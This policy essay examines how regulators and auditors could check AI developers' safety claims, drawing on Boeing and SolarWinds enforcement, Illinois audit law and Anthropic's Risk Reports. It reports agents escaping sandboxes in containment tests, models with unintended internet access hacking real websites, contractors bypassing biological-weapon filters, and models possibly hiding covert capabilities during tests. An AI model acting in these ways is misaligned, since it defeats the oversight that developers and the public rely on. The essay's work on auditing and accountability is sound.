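The SEC's approach in both cases can be summarized in four steps. An enforcer starts with the exact words of a statement, its date and its audience, then lists the facts that a reasonable reader would take from it. For each fact, the enforcer looks for a company record from the same date or earlier that contradicts it. Finally, the enforcer finds out who had seen that record. The case may be fraud if the speaker had seen it, or negligence if the speaker had not but would have by taking reasonable care.

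| Statement | A fact it implies | Records from the time |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing: "as safe as any airplane" | Boeing knew of no unresolved safety problem specific to this plane | The review board's finding; the plan to redesign MCAS |
| Boeing: "no surprise or gap" | Boeing's checks had left no open questions about certification | The missing paperwork; Forkner's chat |
| SolarWinds: it enforced complex passwords | The rule applied to all important systems | Password settings and access logs for each system |
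| An invented AI developer: "Our agents are securely contained" | The developer knew of no recent escape and no unrepaired hole in the sandbox | The incident log; engineers' bug reports |

Choosing the implied facts is the weakest step, because an enforcer can make almost any sentence false by reading too much into it. For example, an enforcer could wrongly read "securely contained" as a promise that escape is impossible. One way to limit this is to put the hidden fact beside the claim and check whether the company could still publish both. Boeing would have had to write that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown and that the company was redesigning the flight software to fix a safety problem, which would have reassured few readers.

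Whether a company's statement about what it knows is true depends on what it knew at the time. If an AI developer says on Monday that it knows of no escapes and finds one in old logs on Thursday, Monday's statement was true. It would have been false if an engineer had reported the escape the previous Friday to someone whose knowledge counts as the company's.

### Five tools that need no agreed metric

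This method works only if the company made a fairly definite claim and kept records. Lawmakers could make it more likely to work by borrowing rules from other fields.

#### Evidence before the claim

The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. This requirement, known as the substantiation doctrine, dates from a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on factors including the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser that says "tests prove" a claim must have tests that prove it.

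The FTC has already applied this to AI. In 2025 it accused the company Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when the detector had been 53% accurate in independent tests on general writing. Workado had trained the tool mainly on academic writing.

A version for safety disclosures might read: "Before claiming that a safeguard works, a developer must hold dated evidence that specialists would consider sufficient for that claim, and must produce it on request." Under such a substantiation rule, having no records is itself a violation, whereas in a fraud case it helps the company because the enforcer can't show what anyone knew. The rule would work less well for a claim like Anthropic's about CB-2, where specialists disagree about what evidence would be sufficient.

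#### The method and all the results

The second rule could require a developer that publishes a test result to state the model version, the number of attempts, the tools and computing power allowed, the grading rule, and any runs it excluded. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating that a reader needs the grading rule to understand any of them.

An enforcer with the raw results could recalculate the score and look for missing runs. Some of those results, such as a model's best answers about pathogens, would be dangerous to publish, but a regulator could receive them in confidence.

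#### Uncertainty that says something

SolarWinds had warned investors that its systems were "vulnerable" to attacks by foreign states. Almost any software company could have issued the same warning, and it gave readers no idea how vulnerable the systems were.

A better rule would require developers to state the range of true values consistent with the result, the known weaknesses most likely to change the conclusion, and a result that would have changed the decision. Regulators could check each part against internal documents. If a developer publishes a range of 1% to 3% when its own statisticians have calculated 1% to 12%, it has made a false statement even though nobody knows the true rate.

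#### A duty to correct

Under American securities law, courts generally expect a company to correct a statement it later learns was false when made. They disagree about whether it must update a statement that was true at first but has become misleading. A rule for AI could cover both: "A developer that learns a published safety statement was false, or has become misleading, must correct it in the same place within ten days and notify the regulator."

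Forkner's chat shows the value of a duty to correct. His statement to the FAA may have been an innocent mistake at first, but it was no longer innocent once he noticed it, and he kept asking the agency to delete MCAS from its report on pilot training. Under such a duty, an enforcer would need to prove only when the chat took place and that he never corrected the statement. Boeing also sold bonds several times in 2019 without changing its public statements about the plane.

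#### A signature

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that also created the crime charged against Cruise, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' periodic financial reports. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the procedures that bring important information to them. An executive who willfully signs a false certificate under the Act's criminal provision faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

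An AI developer's certificate might read: "I have read this report and the incident log. To my knowledge, the report omits no internal finding that contradicts it. I am responsible for the procedure that brings such findings to me, and I have tested it in the past 90 days." Without the last sentence, an executive could sign safely by remaining unaware of contradictory findings. At Boeing, Forkner wrote his messages in November 2016, and according to the investors, Muilenburg learned of them more than two years later.

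The law would have to state that these procedures cover safety findings, because Engelmayer refused to extend the rules on accounting controls to software flaws. An executive's signature also does not guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley, was acquitted in 2005, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

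### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence: "We rigorously monitor our AI agents and have strong safeguards to keep them contained." An enforcer could do little with it. A version that used all five tools might read as follows, with invented figures:

> Between July 1 and September 30, our agents carried out 2.4 million internal tasks. Our software monitored 2.33 million of them (97%). The other 70,000 ran on a research system that we have not yet connected. In 3,000 containment tests of the version now on sale, an agent left its sandbox 12 times (0.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 0.7%). Our staff wrote the tests, and we excluded no runs. We do not know how often the agent recognised that it was being tested. We would have delayed the release if the agent had escaped in more than 1% of tests. We hold the logs behind these figures and will correct any error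 here within ten days. The head of safety has reviewed the logs and certifies that this statement omits no known escape from these three months.

| Part of the statement | What could prove it false |
|---|---|
| 97% of tasks monitored | Server records showing more tasks than the developer counted |
| 12 escapes in 3,000 tests | Test logs, including deleted or repeated runs |
| Tests used the version now on sale | The model's version history |
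| "We do not know" how often it recognised a test | An internal study that had estimated this |
| Release delayed above 1% | Emails showing that managers had agreed to release at any score |
| No known escape omitted | An incident report that the head of safety had received |

The new version is less reassuring, partly by design. A reader can see that 70,000 tasks ran without monitoring and ask what they were. If they included every hacking test, 97% coverage would be a poor measure of the danger, because the figure counts a hacking test and a spelling correction equally. The statement also doesn't show that 1% was a sensible limit.

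### Honest mistakes and deliberate vagueness

A company can satisfy all of these rules and still be wrong about safety. In November 2018, Boeing's engineers believed the fleet could keep flying while they redesigned MCAS, and the FAA agreed, although it wanted the redesign sooner. They had some evidence, since a Lion Air crew had handled the same malfunction the day before the airline's crash. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The next crash came three months after that estimate.

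If Boeing had disclosed the safety problem, the redesign and its reasons for keeping the plane in service, the SEC would probably have had no case over the press release. Some airlines and passengers might have stopped using the plane, but a disclosure law would not have grounded it. Similarly, an AI developer that honestly believes its sandbox is adequate, and documents why, would probably not violate a disclosure law, and the law would not stop it from running agents that later escape.

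The tools could also lead companies to keep worse records. Before the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds, security chiefs feared that it would "weaponize" honest internal assessments, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. A security chief who writes "our access controls are weak" may be asking for a bigger budget, but a prosecutor can read the memo as proof that the company's public statement was false. That fear is reasonable, and urging staff to be candid won't remove it. Substantiation and certification rules help because they make it risky to keep no records. A law could also protect a company that found a problem, recorded it and promptly corrected its public statements.

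A company can avoid most of this liability by being vague. Suppose a developer thinks a precise safety figure has a 5% chance of proving false and costing it $20 million. Publishing the figure then has an expected cost of $1 million, while claiming only "strong safeguards" costs almost nothing. If lawmakers raise the penalty to $100 million, the expected cost rises to $5 million, and even fewer companies will publish a figure. Harsher penalties for false statements could therefore leave the public with fewer statements it can check.

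Requiring the figure changes the calculation if the penalty for omitting it exceeds the $5 million. In this example, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be enough only if a court counted at least six violations. Protecting honest and reasonable errors would lower the 5% and make a smaller penalty sufficient, but some careless mistakes would go unpunished.

The SEC moved in this direction on cybersecurity in December 2023, when it began requiring listed companies to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how they manage cyber risks. The rules do not require companies to report the share of systems with strong passwords or the share of alerts that staff review. A company can therefore comply with a description about as general as SolarWinds' Security Statement, and an enforcer would again have to argue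 about whether "we enforce complex passwords" meant every server.

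## Illinois audits and Anthropic's risk reports

An auditor with access to the servers could settle that argument quickly. Illinois will be the first state to require such audits of frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin on January 1, 2028.

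A ban on false statements starts a year earlier, with almost the same wording as California's, including the good-faith exception. Illinois will not yet require a safety framework in 2027. But large developers already have one under California law, so a false claim about following it could probably violate the Illinois act too.

### What the auditor must judge

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section covers the framework, the reports published with new models, the quarterly summaries of internal risks, and false statements. The incident reporting rules are in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours.

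The lead auditor must sign a report stating whether the developer "substantially complied" and describing any material deviations. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff enough power to carry out the framework.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of documents the company published with redactions. But the company may require the auditor to read material on its premises, without taking notes or making copies. These limits make sense for a model's answers about pathogens, but an auditor who can't copy a log will struggle to recheck it or defend a finding later.

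The developer keeps the full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act gives both offices access only "with redactions", even on request, although National Law Review (2026) says they get the full report. But the act exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could probably get one with a subpoena.

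### Auditing a framework that sets no standard

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to delay a release if an agent escapes in more than 1% of containment tests. An auditor can count the escapes and check them against that limit. A second developer promises "appropriate" measures that bring risk to "acceptable levels", as OpenAI does. The auditor can confirm that a committee met, read the results and called the measures appropriate. The second developer could therefore pass its audit even if its agent escaped in 5% of tests.

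Financial auditors avoid much of this problem because they work with two sets of rules. Auditing standards cover how to gather evidence, and accounting standards determine the right figure. If a company sells a one-year subscription for $1,200 on December 1, it can normally count only $100 as revenue that month. If it counts all $1,200, the auditor can call the accounts wrong, regardless of the company's own policy.

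SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it has no equivalent of the accounting standards that financial statements are audited against. An accounting firm might have to turn down part of the work, because its professional rules require objective, measurable criteria before it gives an opinion.

The false-statement ban partly fills this gap. If a developer announces that its safeguards are adequate when its own tests suggest otherwise, the auditor could report the statement as misleading, even if the framework contains no threshold. The good-faith exception would protect many disputed judgements the first time a company makes them, but a company that repeated the claim after reading the auditor's objection would find it much harder to argue good faith.

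#### Who could write the criteria

The Illinois agency can charge developers for the cost of running the law, but the act gives it no power to write audit criteria.

New York may have more room to do so. Its RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, follows the same template as the California and Illinois laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Its false-statement rule appears to follow California's, and its maximum penalties match those in Illinois. The new office that oversees the law, part of the department that regulates banks and insurers (the Department of Financial Services), appears to have the power to write rules. It might, for example, require every published test result to include the number of attempts and the grading rule. But New York does not require an audit (Latham & Watkins, 2026), so no outsider would routinely check the results against such a rule.

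Criteria could also come from the frameworks. In Illinois, a framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If a standards body published a containment test and a developer adopted it, the auditor would have an outside measure to apply. But a developer could probably comply by explaining why it had adopted no standards.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Anthropic's experience with its own rules supports that argument.

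### Why Anthropic replaced fixed tests with arguments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. It finished one set of tests three days late, and it ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. An auditor could find the late tests by checking dates, but it takes an expert to recognise the weak tests, which matter far more.

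In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. Its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them in advance. The new requirement made the policy more flexible but harder to check. In February 2026, the company admitted that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

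Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 8, 2026, sets no general standard for passing. For known biological weapons, for instance, it recommends that developers give a "strong argument" that their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

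For now, Anthropic publishes its arguments in a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out the evidence about the company's models, the safeguards, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify it. It must also disclose noteworthy cases where the company departed from the safeguards described in the previous report.

The policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The Illinois audit will probably be similar. An external review of a Risk Report goes further, because the reviewer assesses the reasoning, states any disagreements and judges whether the redactions were reasonable. The reviewer sees an almost complete text and can publish criticism as long as it reveals no confidential information.

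But Anthropic has to commission an external review only when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of its board, requests one, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold. Unless it has since changed the policy, its next report, due by mid-February 2027, will need an external review if the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the report's conclusions.

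### What the reviewers found

METR has done most of the published reviews so far.

| Anthropic document | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | METR | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, February 2026 | METR | Published reviews of both the original and a revised version |
| Risk Report, February 2026, section on automated research | METR | Found the conclusion inadequately supported |
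| Risk Report, August 2026 | A Claude model; the trust requested no outside review | Called the report largely faithful, with three criticisms |

"Sabotage" here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) again saw the unredacted text and also assessed Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic revised that report during the review process, and METR published an appendix explaining how its two reviews differed.

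The clearest disagreement came in May 2026, over Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the model. METR was criticising the argument and did not find that the risk was high. Its criticism would be of little use to an enforcer in a fraud case if Anthropic sincerely believed its conclusion, but it could be the main exhibit under a rule that required companies to have sufficient evidence before making a claim.

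For the August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for misrepresentations and omissions. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The model noted its conflict of interest, then criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also wrote that Anthropic had played down repeated failures to keep certain data out of training, and had completely redacted an informative incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not rewrite the report to address them.

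This exercise is surprisingly candid, but it isn't independent, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and chose what it could see. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* had already warned that Risk Reports, though valuable, still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to block requests for help with biological weapons. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that these classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and roughly 133 million exchanges took place on them. Outside vendors screened the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have kept out even the less skilled attackers covered by Anthropic's CB-1 threshold.

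The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer received the traffic.

Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and another 378 were deliberate attempts to test the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the search could have missed requests that built up gradually.

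Anthropic also described a separate failure, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

An Illinois audit might not have caught the missing filters. An auditor who checked whether the classifiers had screened a sample of logged conversations would have found nothing wrong, because the unscreened conversations weren't in the logs. To detect the gap, the auditor would have had to compare the number of exchanges the servers handled with the number the classifiers screened. Financial auditors similarly compare shipping records with invoices to find sales that a company left out of its accounts. The act does not require AI auditors to make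 this kind of comparison.

Anthropic has since corrected its February report, which rated the biological risk from its models as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. It now thinks the risk at the time was "low". If California argued that the February rating was a false statement, Anthropic could say it had believed the rating, and the case would depend on whether Anthropic had acted reasonably in overlooking a system with 50,000 users.

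### How to attack a safety case

Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble safety cases, which other dangerous industries have used for decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit a safety case to a regulator, which could reject it. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this platform is safe enough to operate", then breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

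A reviewer can challenge the evidence, the steps that connect the claims, or the list of dangers. In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz challenged all three parts of Anthropic's argument about misaligned models.

Anthropic divided the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each, it considered how likely the problem was, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm its safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepted the formula but doubted that anyone could measure its quantities.

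Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably reveal a model that persistently behaved badly. Mowshowitz replied that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This is good evidence against assuming that somebody would notice bad behavior, though it doesn't prove that the monitoring of everyday internal use is equally weak.

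The most damaging criticism is often of an assumption that several claims share. Anthropic acknowledged that much of its case would fail if its models had strong "covert capabilities", the ability to plan and act without revealing it. Most of the evidence against such capabilities comes from tests, and a model that had them might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic is probably right about its current models.

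A hypothetical example shows how much one shared assumption can matter. Suppose that, if a model has no covert capabilities, there is a 1% chance that it is dangerously misaligned, a 10% chance that monitoring misses this, and a 10% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model does have covert capabilities, in which case the three figures are 20%, 90% and 50%, and the risk is 9%. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 9%, or about 0.46%, which is 46 times the original estimate even though the assumption of no covert capabilities is 95% likely to hold.

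Finally, a reviewer can look for dangers that the list leaves out. Anthropic examined eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or escaping with its own weights. Mowshowitz objected that the analysis focused on intentional harm, when most of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. The February report also omitted the contractor platforms, which even careful analysis of every listed danger would not have revealed.

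These attacks can weaken an argument without proving its conclusion false. Anthropic thought its reasoning probably still supported a "very low" rating for misalignment, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Senior staff disagreed about the change. No published probability separates the two ratings.

The reliability of a safety case also depends on the people who check it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case unresolved, and that the independent adviser had supported the safety case without reading the contractor's reports.

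### Four levels of assurance

An audit report should therefore explain how closely the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this in January 2026. The table applies them to the claim "our agents are securely contained", with invented conclusions in the last column.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company, usually about one system | "The model we received did not escape in our tests" |
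| 2 | More confidential records, fewer company assurances and a view of the whole company | "The records and interviews we examined support the claim, including for internal use" |
| 3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | "We checked the claim against systems throughout the company" |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception | "The company is not hiding escapes that would change our conclusion" |

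Level 1 describes the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI and recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two higher levels are not yet achievable.

The Illinois audit seems closest to Level 2, because the auditor gets confidential material and must assess the company's controls. But the act does not set a level. One auditor might spend two weeks at a company and another six months, and both could write that it had "substantially complied". To see the difference, readers would have to compare the methodology sections, which the company might have redacted.

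A higher audit level makes a finding more reliable but does not make the criteria stricter. If a company's framework is vague, even a Level 4 audit would only establish, almost beyond doubt, that the company had followed it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under SB 315, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different firm the next year. An auditor who expects to lose the contract over a critical report has a reason to soften it. The act also doesn't clearly prohibit an auditor from selling consulting services to the developer.

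Arthur Andersen had this conflict as Enron's auditor. In 2000, the energy company paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to listed companies they audit, and required the partner in charge to rotate off the audit after five years. Illinois has no rotation rule for AI auditors. Its penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who signed a false report would have to be pursued under other laws.

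Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want research into ways to pay auditors without depending on the company under review. Waiting periods would be a burden in such a small field. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at the California office that receives developers' incident reports.

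Auditors also depend on employees speaking to them frankly. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress set up after Enron to oversee accounting firms. The new body could withdraw the accreditation of firms that did poor work, and the government would approve its standards. That would improve the audits, but in accounting a body separate from the board writes the rules for how companies count their revenue, and AI safety has no equivalent of that rule-writing body yet.
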